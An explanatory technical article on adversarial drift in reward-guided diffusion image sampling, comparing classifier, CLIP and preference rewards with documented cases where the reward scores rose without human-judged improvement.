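# Adversarial drift in diffusion sampling guided by a reward

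## How a reward steers a diffusion model, and three ways its score can rise

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Reward guidance steers the model during sampling without changing its weights. At each step, the sampler also shifts the image in the direction that raises the output of a second function, the reward, which scores images for something the user wants, such as membership in a class, a match with a text prompt, or visual appeal. Sometimes these shifts raise the score without improving the image, because they add patterns that real images do not have and that people do not see as an improvement. This failure is called adversarial drift. Distinguishing it from other gains in the score requires knowing how the sampler works, where the common rewards come from, and what the two together are supposed to produce.

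### From noise to an image

To train a diffusion model, its makers take a finished image x₀ and mix it with Gaussian noise ε. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, write the mixture as

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + σₜ · ε, with σₜ = √(1 − αₜ)

Here each timestep t stands for a fixed noise level. When αₜ is 0.01, for example, the picture has a weight of 0.1 and the noise a weight of about 0.995, so the picture is almost invisible. The network learns to predict ε from xₜ and t. Generation reverses the noising process. It starts from pure noise and gradually modifies the image until a realistic picture remains, as *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes. Papers differ in which direction they count time, so "early" here always means high noise and "late" means low noise, close to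 the finished image.

Predicting the noise amounts to estimating a gradient. Let pₜ(xₜ) be the probability density of noisy images at level t. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log pₜ(xₜ), has one entry per pixel value and gives the direction of change that increases the noisy image's probability density fastest. Researchers call this gradient "the score", but a reward's output is also called a score, so below "score function" means the gradient and plain "score" means the reward's output. If ε̂ is the network's noise prediction, the score function is approximately −ε̂/σₜ.

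The same prediction also yields a guess at the finished picture. Solving the mixing equation for x₀, with ε̂ in place of the true noise, gives the clean estimate:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜ · ε̂) / √αₜ

Statisticians know this as Tweedie's formula, and *Injecting Measurement Information Yields a Fast and Noise-Robust Diffusion-Based Inverse Problem Solver* (2025) includes a proof that the exact score function turns it into the average of all finished images that could lie behind xₜ, each weighted by its probability. Ye, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *TFG*, attach the condition that matters in practice: the equality holds only for a perfectly trained network. Flow models, a close relative of diffusion models, predict a velocity v instead of the noise, and there the clean estimate is zₜ − t · v, as Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, write it. (The letter z marks a latent, a compressed version of the image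 that a decoder network turns into pixels.)

At an early step, many different images are compatible with the same noise, so the clean estimate, which is their mean, is a blur. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a model of human preference to score the clean estimates along a 40-step generation. Every estimate scored low up to about step 15. Better generations began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the reward could generally distinguish good runs from bad ones only after step 30.

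### One guided step

An unguided sampler replaces xₜ with a slightly less noisy image. A guided sampler does that and adds one more term:

xₜ₋₁ = denoise(xₜ) + s · ∇ r(x̂₀(xₜ))

The expression denoise(xₜ) is the model's ordinary step. The function r is the target reward, whose gradient steers the sampling. Its input is the clean estimate x̂₀ because a reward built for finished images is of little use on noise. The symbol ∇ is the gradient with respect to the noisy image xₜ, which shows what small change to xₜ would raise the reward of the predicted finished image. The number s is the guidance scale. A larger s pushes the image harder toward the reward but risks pushing it away from anything the model would have produced by itself. At the next step, the denoiser processes the shifted image and may remove part of the shift.

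Shen and colleagues subtract the gradient of a loss, which is the same as adding the gradient of a reward, as in the formula above, when the loss is −r. Computing this term takes a lot of computation because the clean estimate depends on the generator's output, so the gradient has to be backpropagated through the reward model, the decoder and the whole generator. Jeon and Kim give this as their reason for looking for a method that needs less computation.

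Guidance of this sort grew out of an older method, classifier guidance, which uses a classifier that takes the noisy image itself as input rather than an estimate of the clean image. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) used this method to steer a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient, and found that they could trade variety among the samples for fidelity. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes how to train the diffusion model, separately train a classifier on images at all noise levels, and add that classifier's gradient at each step. Every new target requires an extra training run, and *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) notes that a ready-made classifier generally cannot replace the noise-trained one.

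Feeding the clean estimate to an off-the-shelf reward gets round the extra training. It also changes what the sampler computes. In the exact theory, the guidance term at noise level t is the gradient of

log E[ exp(λ · r(x₀)) | xₜ ]

where E[… | xₜ] is the average over all finished images compatible with xₜ and λ sets the strength of the reward. The exact term rates each possible finished image and then averages the results. The shortcut averages the images first and rates the average. Suppose that two finished pictures are equally likely, a dog facing left and a dog facing right, and that each has a reward of 1. Their average is a double exposure, which might have a reward of −1, and the shortcut follows the gradient at the double exposure. Shen and colleagues cite a proof that the shortcut does not, in general, approximate the exact term. Their own defence of it comes from optimisation: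 under certain smoothness conditions it reliably lowers the loss at the late steps. That is a weaker promise, since a lower loss is a higher score and nothing more.

A network could in principle be trained to predict a reward from a noisy image xₜ. Ye and colleagues define the value it should match as the average of the clean predictor's output over the finished images that xₜ could have come from. Xu and colleagues argue that noise-trained guidance contradicts the way preference data is produced, since annotators can only judge finished images. This slightly overstates the problem, because the target that Ye and colleagues define uses only scores of finished images. But each reward would need its own training run, which users of off-the-shelf rewards want to avoid.

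### The rewards in common use

The simplest reward is the log-probability that an image classifier assigns to a chosen class. The classifier is usually trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CLIP similarity uses a free-text prompt instead of a class. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that map their inputs into the same vector space, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the prompt's.

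The LAION aesthetic predictor scores an image without using the prompt. The non-profit LAION built it from people's ratings of how much they liked an image, on a scale from 1 to 10 (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). Three other rewards predict which of several images for the same prompt a person would choose. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore, *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, and Xu and colleagues introduced ImageReward.

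| Reward | Backbone | Training data | Takes the prompt as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | varies; ResNet-50 is a common choice | photographs with class labels | no, a class label |
| CLIP similarity | CLIP | images with their captions | yes |
| LAION aesthetic predictor V2 | linear layer on CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1-to-10 ratings of photographs, generated images and logos | no |
| PickScore | CLIP-H | 583,747 examples from users of a web app | yes |
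| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 645,090 comparisons by hired annotators | yes |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another image-and-text network | most of a set of 136,892 pairs compared by hired annotators | yes |

Four of the six rewards are built on CLIP, and PickScore and HPSv2 start from the same size of CLIP model. These four may share CLIP's weaknesses, so checking with one of them may miss flaws that come from steering with another.

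The aesthetic predictor is the simplest of the learned rewards. Schuhmann's team tried adding networks with several layers on top of CLIP, and some had slightly lower prediction error, but the team kept a single linear layer because its rankings looked best to them. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes the added part as a multi-layer network, but LAION's own account is the better authority. Because the layer is linear, steering by this predictor means pushing the image's CLIP vector along one fixed direction.

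On the HPSv2 test set, Wu, Hao and colleagues report that plain CLIP picks the image people preferred in 65.1% of pairs, ImageReward in 74.0%, the aesthetic predictor in 76.8%, PickScore in 79.8% and HPSv2 in 83.3%, while two individual humans agree on 78.1%. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, however, Kirstain and colleagues found the aesthetic predictor no better than random guessing. Part of the reason is probably that the HPSv2 test set compares strong generators with much weaker ones, so favouring the more polished image helps a lot. These accuracies describe photographs and the ordinary output of image generators. None of the annotators judged images optimised against the reward, so a high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the reward will be reliable on such images.

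### What guidance is supposed to sample

Raising the reward as far as possible is not the stated goal of reward guidance. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, give the usual formulation, in which the sampler should draw images from the tilted distribution

p_tilted(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λ · r(x))

where p(x) is the model's own distribution. If the model considers two images equally probable and one has a reward higher by 1, then with λ = 2 the better one should turn up e² times as often, or about 7.4 times. When r is the log-probability of a class and λ = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule and the result is the model's distribution of images of that class. The guidance scale s in the sampling step carries λ together with a factor that depends on the noise schedule, so the two numbers are related but seldom equal.

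A one-dimensional case shows how moderate the goal is. Suppose the model produces numbers with mean μ and variance v, and the reward is −(x − a)², which is highest at a. The tilted distribution then has its mean a fraction 2λv/(1 + 2λv) of the way from μ to a, and its variance is v/(1 + 2λv). With λv = 1, the mean moves two thirds of the way to a and the variance falls to a third of its original value, so the samples shift toward a but remain spread out. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that a widely used approximation of the guidance term overshoots this target even in this simple case, which involves no neural network.

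The factor p(x) limits the reward's effect, so an image to which the model gives almost no probability should remain very rare even if its score is high. But if λ is large enough, exp(λ · r(x)) can outweigh a very small p(x).

### Three ways a score can rise

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels is a list of 786,432 numbers, and nearly every such list looks like static. The lists that look like photographs, paintings or drawings form a thin region, called the image manifold, in the space of all such lists. The term is an idealisation, because the region has no sharp edge that anyone can compute. In practice, people judge whether a picture lies on the manifold by eye or by the probability a good generative model assigns to it.

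A reward is trained on images on or near the manifold, and its output elsewhere can be arbitrary. Adversarial examples are the best-known symptom. To make one, an attacker takes a photograph that a classifier labels correctly, computes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels, and changes each pixel by an amount too small for the eye to notice. The classifier then gives a different label, often with high confidence, while a person sees no difference. Shen and colleagues describe minimal perturbations that cause disproportionate changes in the output. A guided sampler also changes an image along the gradient of a classifier or reward, and *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* states that one can interpret classifier guidance as a gradient-based adversarial attack. Unlike an attacker, the sampler denoises the image between one shift and the next.

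So a higher score after guidance can mean different things. One possibility is that the image is better. For example, if the prompt asked for a red cube on a blue one, guidance may have corrected an image that would otherwise have had the colours swapped. Rewards do carry information about whether an image is better. Kirstain and colleagues generated many images per prompt, varying the starting noise and adding stock phrases to the prompt, and kept the one with the highest PickScore. Human raters preferred it to the plain model's image 71.4% of the time. Keeping the highest-scoring of n images is called best-of-n, and it uses no gradients.

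A score can also rise merely because a realistic picture suits the reward's bias. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, ran the LAION aesthetic predictor on about 330,000 images of art. Among paintings from the WikiArt collection, cityscapes had a median score of 5.97 and abstract paintings a median of 4.94. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6, whereas 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès passed 6.5, a mark that only one of 762 Picassos reached. The audit scored existing pictures and involved no guidance, but a sampler guided by this reward could raise its score by making every picture more like a realistic cityscape or portrait, even when the prompt asked for something abstract. Kirstain and colleagues noticed a related bias in PickScore, which often chooses a more attractive image than CLIP does, sometimes one that is less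 faithful to the prompt. A reward that favours saturated colour would similarly push samples toward gaudy pictures that could still pass as photographs.

In the remaining case, adversarial drift, the image moves off the manifold and the target reward rises, but people see no matching improvement. Shen and colleagues observed that guidance with an off-the-shelf classifier can reach a low loss even in runs where the guidance failed, which they attributed to adversarial gradients. One image can show all three effects at once, with a better composition, a house style nobody requested and meaningless texture.

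Papers often call both of the last two reward hacking. Dandapanthula and Boffi use the term for samples that over-optimise the reward at the expense of fidelity to the learned distribution. That includes their one-dimensional example, although a reward as simple as −(x − a)² has no adversarial patterns. But the two problems need different fixes. A bias is part of r, and r is part of the goal, so even a perfect sampler of the tilted distribution would reproduce it. Fixing it takes a different reward, a second reward beside the first, or less weight on either. Adversarial drift, at moderate λ, is a departure from the goal, so it can help to keep the reward and change how its gradient reaches the image. Best-of-n only chooses among images that the model produced unaided, so it picks up a reward's bias toward cityscapes as readily as guidance does. But it doesn't use the reward's gradient, so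 it can't add a texture that the model would never have made.

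## Recognising the failure: documented cases

To show that a guided image has drifted, researchers need evidence that the target reward rose and that people saw no matching improvement. Published cases seldom include both. Some rely on what the researchers saw in their own samples, and one relies on a single run. The best-documented case is also one of the oldest, a 2021 comparison in which human evaluators' judgments contradicted the reward scores.

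### A class probability of 50% without the class

Dhariwal and Nichol encountered the problem in their first experiments with classifier guidance. They trained a diffusion model on ImageNet without labels and steered it toward a chosen class with a classifier trained on noisy images. By Bayes' rule, a guidance scale of 1 should be correct. At that scale, the classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50% on the finished samples, but the samples did not match the class on visual inspection. The paper's samples for the class "Pembroke Welsh corgi" are unconvincing at scale 1 and fit the breed much better at scale 10. Raising the scale also increased the classifier's probability to nearly 100%.

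ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the probability of any particular class, averaged over images of all classes, is about 0.1%. Guidance had raised it to 50%, about 500 times that average, without producing the animal.

The paper also reports metrics for the whole set of generated images. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of generated and real images inside Inception-V3, a network trained to classify ImageNet. A lower FID is better. The Inception Score is high when such a network classifies each image confidently and finds many different classes across the set. Precision estimates the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall estimates the share of real images that fall among the generated ones.

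| Guidance scale, model without labels | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no guidance | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

At scale 1 the images were slightly worse than with no guidance on every measure except recall. The weak guidance had raised the classifier's output and moved the samples a little away from real photographs, which fits a mild form of adversarial drift. Alternatively, the samples may have had real features of the class, such as a coat colour or a typical background, which can raise a classifier's output without a recognisable dog in the image.

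A low guidance scale doesn't make the score trustworthy. In this case, more guidance fixed the problem, and Dhariwal and Nichol state that they could raise the scale by a factor of ten without obtaining adversarial examples. Most of the results in the table are consistent with that. One variant of FID, which compares spatial features and so is more sensitive to layout, worsened from 6.35 without guidance to 10.40 at scale 10, but the loss of variety would also raise it.

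In the same paper, guidance at scale 1 improved FID from 10.94 to 4.59 and precision from 0.69 to 0.82 when the diffusion model had learned the class labels. The gradient was useful to this model even though it could not produce the right class unaided. This suggests more caution when the reward favours outputs the model would rarely produce without guidance.

### Whether the quality metrics were fooled as well

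FID and the Inception Score may be unreliable for judging classifier guidance, because both are computed with an ImageNet classifier and guidance follows the gradient of another. If that gradient adds patterns that fool the guiding classifier, the same patterns may also fool the classifier used for the metrics, and the scores would improve without the images getting better.

Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans raised this objection in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* and answered it by building a form of guidance with no classifier in it. They trained one diffusion network to predict noise both with a class label c and without one. At each step the sampler then uses

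ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(xₜ, c) − w · ε̂(xₜ)

in place of the ordinary prediction. The formula exaggerates whatever difference the label makes, and w sets by how much, with w = 0 meaning no guidance. No classifier gradient appears in it. Ho and Salimans add that the output of an unconstrained network is in general not the gradient of any function, so the combined step cannot be a gradient-based attack on some hidden classifier either.

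The metrics still improved. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps, FID fell from 7.27 without guidance to 2.43 at w = 0.3, and the Inception Score rose from 82 to 158. Dhariwal and Nichol's best FID at that resolution with classifier guidance was 2.97. Stronger guidance raised the Inception Score further, to 421 at w = 4, but FID rose to 21.53, about three times the unguided value.

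Ho and Salimans show that a sampler can improve these metrics without attacking a classifier, and they claim no more than that. The classifier-guided sampler may still have improved its scores by attacking its classifier, since two methods can reach similar scores in different ways.

Human ratings suggest that the gradient of an ordinary classifier is partly adversarial, as had been suspected. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* compares guidance by an ordinary classifier with guidance by a robust one, meaning a classifier trained to withstand adversarial examples. Evaluators chose between paired images, one from each method, and a pair counted as decided only if one image received a required share of the votes. Evaluators preferred the robust classifier's images at every threshold from 50% to 80%. At 50%, the robust classifier won 61.5% of the pairs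 and the ordinary one 31.5%. If the ordinary gradient had contained nothing adversarial, robust training should have made little difference. Robust training changes a classifier in other ways too, so the result is not conclusive, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that ordinary classifier guidance was wholly free of the problem.

Ho and Salimans's answer also covers only class labels and classifiers trained on noisy images. A text-and-image reward such as CLIP needs a separate test, and it performed badly in that test.

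### CLIP guidance against human raters

GLIDE is a text-to-image model from OpenAI. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) trained a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters to produce 64 by 64 pixel images from a caption, and a second model to enlarge them to 256 by 256. They then compared two ways of making the images follow the caption more closely. Classifier-free guidance used the caption in place of the class label, and CLIP guidance used CLIP similarity as the reward.

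Nichol and colleagues trained their own CLIP model for the steering, using noisy images and the same noise schedule as the diffusion model. They did this because hobbyists who guided diffusion models with the public CLIP, which was trained only on clean images, typically needed image augmentations and extra loss terms to get recognisable pictures. In a side experiment with an ImageNet model, a noise-trained CLIP without these additions produced images of equal or higher quality than a popular program that used the public CLIP with them.

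For the main comparison, the team generated images for captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and varied both guidance scales. Classifier-free guidance gave the best or nearly the best trade-off between FID and Inception Score, and between precision and recall. But at a given FID, CLIP guidance reached a much higher CLIP score. Someone who compared only CLIP score and FID would have chosen CLIP guidance, and could not have seen the problem from FID.

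Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was "finding adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model", so they had people judge the images. Evaluators saw two images and chose the more photorealistic one or, in a separate task, the one that better matched the caption. A tie counted as half a win for each side. The team first had evaluators compare a range of scales within each method, and they preferred 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance. (The two scales multiply different quantities, so the smaller one does not mean weaker guidance.) The final comparison therefore used CLIP guidance at the scale people liked best, so an excessive scale can't explain the result.

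The results are Elo scores, which come from the rating system used in chess. A method rated D points above another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their comparisons.

| Sampling method | Photorealism (Elo) | Caption match (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP guidance, scale 2.0 | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free guidance, scale 3.0 | 82.7 | 110.9 |

By that formula, evaluators would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 71% of the time for photorealism and about 62% of the time for caption match. The second figure is more damaging because a CLIP score is supposed to measure caption match.

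CLIP guidance would win about 69% of comparisons against unguided samples on caption match, so the gradient carried information about the caption, and following it improved the match. For photorealism the figure is only 52%, which is too close to even to count as a gain with 1,000 comparisons. Only part of the rise in CLIP score was therefore real, and that part could not be identified from the score alone.

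It is less certain what the unreal part consisted of. "Adversarial examples" was a hypothesis, and the ratings test only one consequence of it, that people's judgments would differ from CLIP's scores. A bias in CLIP would also produce that difference. For instance, a CLIP model might score a picture higher for including every noun in the caption, even if the picture contains no strange pattern. The flat photorealism rating fits adversarial drift somewhat better, since images that merely suited a bias could have gained realism along with caption match, as the classifier-free ones did.

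Two features of the set-up make the case more serious for anyone who relies on similar checks. First, training the steering model on noisy images, which gives a reward meaningful gradients at early steps, did not prevent the failure. Second, the undeserved gain carried over to the CLIP score even though a different CLIP model computed it. The scoring model was the public ViT-B/16, while the steering model was a larger network that took half of its training images from the public model's training data.

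### Rewards trained only on clean images

Shen and colleagues steered an ImageNet diffusion model toward the class "indigo bird" with an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 classifier, applied to the model's estimate of the clean image. They recorded the classifier's loss at every step and, for reference, computed its loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds. The loss fluctuated during the early steps and then dropped quickly. Guidance succeeded in one run, but another produced a failed image even though its loss also reached a low level, so the failure could not be detected from the loss alone.

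This is a single failed run, and Shen and colleagues don't report how often such runs occur. To support their diagnosis of adversarial gradients, they separately started from a random background, with no diffusion model, and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps. The gradient of a noise-trained classifier produced something that resembled the target bird, while the gradient of the off-the-shelf ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable. This makes adversarial drift the likely explanation for the failed run but doesn't prove it, because a realistic picture of some other blue bird could also have a low loss through an ordinary classification error.

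Shen and colleagues also compared several guidance methods on text prompts. Each method steered an ImageNet diffusion model with CLIP-B/16, and a larger model, CLIP-L/14, scored the results as a precaution against adversarial images scoring highly. Universal Guidance and FreeDoM occasionally produced misshapen objects, and Shen and colleagues consider adversarial gradients the likely cause. LGD-MC and MPGD tended to leave out parts of the prompt. Universal Guidance and FreeDoM had the higher CLIP scores, 25.7 and 25.9 against 24.3 and 25.1. This ranking is defensible as a measure of prompt match, since a deformed dog is still closer to "a dog" than no dog, but the CLIP-L/14 scores did not reveal the problem with the shapes.

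### Preference and aesthetic rewards

The recent cases, which involve rewards for human preference or beauty, depend more on descriptions of what the images look like, because these rewards don't specify an object that a person can check for, as a class or caption does.

*Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan et al., 2026) examined images from SDXL, an open text-to-image model, as direct noise optimisation pushed up their PickScore. Like reward guidance, this method follows the reward's gradient and keeps the model's weights fixed, but it changes the random noise fed to the sampler instead of the denoising steps. Each optimisation step generates a complete image, computes how the reward would change if the noise were slightly different, and alters the noise to increase the reward. The next step generates the image again from the altered noise.

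The paper follows four images over 30 such steps. Their average PickScore rose from 22.66 to 24.55 after five steps and 26.03 after thirty, so more than half of the gain came in the first five steps. One image peaked at 26.07 after 20 steps and finished at 25.57. As the optimisation went on, unnatural noise patterns appeared in finely textured regions, and Ye, Duan and colleagues describe the outcome as severe image collapse. This happened even though direct noise optimisation includes a penalty meant to keep the altered noise statistically similar to Gaussian noise.

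If the description is right, this is the clearest visual example of adversarial drift among these cases. Nobody would expect a model of human preference to reward grain, yet the grain grew as the score climbed. The final scores are also suspicious when compared with the paper's own gradient-free search, which averaged 23.90 on the same model with a budget of 200 candidates per prompt, although over different prompts. Still, the evidence is four images without human ratings, and it comes from a paper that proposes a competing method.

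In the same paper, Ye, Duan and colleagues also added small disturbances of a fixed size to the starting noise. The coarse ones changed the picture a great deal and the fine ones hardly at all. This is only weak evidence against the earlier finding, because the experiment didn't test fine-grained changes made by an optimiser that picks its direction from the reward's gradient and repeats the move 30 times.

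For the LAION aesthetic predictor, the closest case also comes from noise optimisation. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) optimised the aesthetic score of images for prompts that name animals, and checked the results with ImageReward and HPSv2, which were not used in the optimisation. Without a constraint on the noise, the aesthetic score rose while image quality stagnated or declined, and cartoon-like artifacts appeared. These artifacts are harder to classify than the grain, because they could be patterns that raise only this predictor's score, or the predictor could give higher scores to images that look drawn.

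In a deliberately crude experiment, *MIRA* (2025) uses image brightness as the reward and prompts the model for a black animal. After 50 steps of direct noise optimisation, the picture was overly white and unrealistic. Brightness is a simple function of the pixels with no hidden weaknesses, and the picture really had become brighter, so a less easily fooled reward would not have helped. The failure occurred because the reward conflicted with the prompt and the optimiser pushed it too far.

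Published examples of an aesthetic reward misleading a sampler that it guides step by step are harder to find. More descriptions come from work that trains the image model on a reward, which changes the model's weights. Training gives the reward's flaws many more chances to accumulate than a single guided run does. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often guidance will cause a problem, but they do show which faults in an image the rewards fail to penalise. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that late in such a training run, at step 780, people appeared in pictures where they did not belong and the style shifted toward animation. The reward model in that paper also tended to favour an attractive image with a small mismatch to the prompt over a plainer one that followed it strictly.

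*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers rewards for aesthetics, human preference and the match between image and text. Each reward introduced its own biases, but none penalised structural artifacts, and the trained models kept producing them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists low-level pixel artifacts, larger geometric distortions and a loss of variety among the samples. Geometric distortion is weaker evidence of adversarial drift than fine grain, because the gradient may have introduced it to the image as a way of raising the score, or it may appear only because the reward does not penalise it.

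### Visible signs and what they suggest

Image models produce odd hands and melted objects even without guidance, so it is useful to compare a guided image with an unguided one that started from the same noise. If both have the defect, the reward did not cause it. If only the guided image has it, it helps to ask whether an illustrator or photographer could have made that picture on purpose. Bias in the reward usually produces a coherent picture with the wrong content or style, whereas adversarial drift tends to leave marks that belong to no style. Some drift leaves no visible marks, and the only clue is then a score that rises sharply while the picture hardly changes.

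| Visible sign | Where it appeared | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Grain or noise in fine texture that grows as the score rises | noise optimisation for PickScore | adversarial drift |
| High class probability, but the picture does not show the class | classifier guidance at scale 1; the "indigo bird" run | adversarial drift, or a plain classification error if the picture is realistic |
| Misshapen objects where the unguided image has sound ones | CLIP guidance; training on several rewards | adversarial drift, or a reward that is indifferent to structure |
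| Cartoon-like artifacts | noise optimisation for the aesthetic score | either adversarial drift or bias |
| People whom the prompt did not ask for | training on a preference reward | bias |
| A slide toward animation or another house style | training on a preference reward | bias |
| An attractive picture that neglects part of the prompt | training on a preference reward | bias |
| A subject altered to suit the reward, such as a white animal for "black" | noise optimisation for brightness | a reward that conflicts with the prompt |
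| Saturated colours | strong classifier-free guidance (w = 3), with no reward involved | neither by itself; lower the classifier-free scale first |

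## Choosing the reward model: why its gradient can point away from real images

A reward's gradient has one number for each pixel value, the slope of the reward when that value alone changes. Two rewards can be equally accurate on photographs and still have very different slopes, so accuracy is a weak predictor of how well a reward will steer sampling.

### Slopes that training leaves open

A reward model's training images lie on or near the image manifold, so training barely constrains how the model's output changes when an image moves off the manifold.

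An invented case with two pixels shows the problem. Suppose that the two pixels have the same value in every real image, so that the manifold is the line x₁ = x₂, and that people prefer brighter images. The reward r = x₁ fits their preferences exactly. So does

r = x₁ + c · (x₁ − x₂)

for any number c, because the bracket is zero on every real image. The gradient of this reward is (1 + c, −c). With c = 10 it is (11, −10), which brightens one pixel and darkens the other. Only about 0.2% of its squared length lies along the line of real images, so following it raises the reward almost entirely by making the pixels differ. In a real network, the architecture and the training procedure limit how steep such slopes become, but they don't remove them.

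In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad cite a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret to support a similar point about classifiers. A classifier computes a raw output for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by comparing them. Adding the same arbitrary function to every logit changes the logits' gradients but not the probabilities, training loss or accuracy. However, classifier guidance normally follows the gradient of a log-probability, in which the added function cancels, so the proof matters only for samplers that use the logits in some other way. The two-pixel argument doesn't have this limitation, because the reward itself changes off the manifold.

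A misleading gradient can also come from patterns that occur in real images. Kawar, Ganz and Elad cite a finding by Tsipras and colleagues that ordinary training can make a classifier rely on features that correlate only weakly with the class. For example, if a faint texture is slightly more common in photographs of one dog breed, the classifier can improve its accuracy by using it. The gradient then points towards a stronger texture, although no person would recognise the breed by it.

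### Tiny changes across many pixels

An image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours has 196,608 values. As an illustration, suppose that the values run from 0 to 1, that the reward's gradient has a mean absolute size of 0.001 per value, and that the reward is linear over the range in question. Now change every value by 2/255, or two brightness levels, in whichever direction raises the reward. The reward rises by

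196,608 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.5

If the reward is a log-probability, this change makes the class almost five times as probable, yet few people would notice it. The effects of random changes to each entry would mostly cancel. If every entry of the gradient has an absolute value of exactly 0.001, a random change of the same size typically shifts the reward by about 0.0035, some 440 times less than the change that follows the gradient. A reward can therefore barely react to ordinary noise and still react strongly to a change along its gradient. The value 0.001 is arbitrary, and real rewards are approximately linear only over small changes.

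The share of such a change that leads to other realistic images depends on the manifold. Suppose the manifold has 100 independent directions near some image, such as the dog's pose or the angle of the light, and the gradient points in a random direction in the 196,608-dimensional pixel space. On average, 100/196,608 of the gradient's squared length, or about 0.05%, lies along the manifold. For a short step along the gradient, the gain in reward splits in the same proportion, so about 99.95% of it comes from leaving the manifold.

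Both assumptions are crude. The local dimension of the manifold is unknown and surely varies from image to image, and the gradient of a trained reward is not random. In an image generator, attention logits set how much each part of the picture influences the others. Jeon and Kim measured how strongly a reward depends on these logits in one block of a generator. For a point on an object, 55% of the strongest entries fell on that object, which covered 15% of the image on average. The gradient therefore carries information about content. But even if 5% of its squared length lay along the manifold, a hundred times the share expected for a random direction, the other 95% would point off the manifold.

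### The denoiser as a filter

Reward guidance works better than these numbers suggest, partly because the denoiser can filter the gradient before it reaches the image. The sampler needs the gradient of r(x̂₀(xₜ)) with respect to the noisy image xₜ. By the chain rule, this is the reward's gradient at the clean estimate, here called g, multiplied by the derivative of the clean estimate. For a perfect denoiser the result is

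∇ r(x̂₀(xₜ)) = (√αₜ / σₜ²) · Cov[x₀ | xₜ] · g

Cov[x₀ | xₜ] is a covariance matrix. Each entry measures how two pixel values vary together across the finished images that could have produced xₜ when noise was added.

In terms of the score function, the clean estimate is (xₜ + σₜ² ∇ log pₜ(xₜ)) / √αₜ. Its derivative is (I + σₜ² ∇² log pₜ(xₜ)) / √αₜ, where I is the identity matrix. The numerator equals (αₜ/σₜ²) · Cov[x₀ | xₜ], so the derivative is (√αₜ/σₜ²) · Cov[x₀ | xₜ]. Shen and colleagues give the same relation but print √αₜ in the denominator, although under their own definition of xₜ, it belongs in the numerator.

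Multiplying the gradient by the covariance matrix scales its component in each direction by how much the possible images vary in that direction. If the images differ in the dog's pose, the component that changes the pose remains. If none of them contains a pixel-level checker pattern, the variance in that direction is zero and the component that would add the pattern is removed. In the two-pixel case, the matrix turns (11, −10) into a multiple of (1, 1), which brightens both pixels equally. The result is the same for every c, so the part of the gradient that training did not determine has no effect.

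This protection weakens as the noise falls. In a simple Gaussian model, the filter multiplies the gradient along a direction in which images have variance v by √αₜ · v / (αₜ · v + σₜ²). Suppose images vary with a standard deviation of 1 along one meaningful direction and 0.01 along a direction of fine texture. At αₜ = 0.5, the filter passes the gradient about 5,000 times as strongly along the meaningful direction as along the texture direction. When σₜ has fallen to 0.01, it passes it only twice as strongly. The filter also doesn't remove a reward's biases, such as a bias toward saturated colors or attractive subjects, because real images vary in these ways too.

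A trained denoiser filters less reliably than a perfect one. Training minimises the error of its noise prediction, but the filter depends on the derivative of that prediction, which can be wrong even where the prediction is good. The added noise gives the denoiser training examples in every direction around an image, which most rewards lack, but at late steps those examples lie very close to the image. The prediction itself may also become unreliable after guidance has pushed a sample away from the noisy images used in training. The failed "indigo bird" run used a set-up that differentiates through the denoiser, so the learned filter was not enough there.

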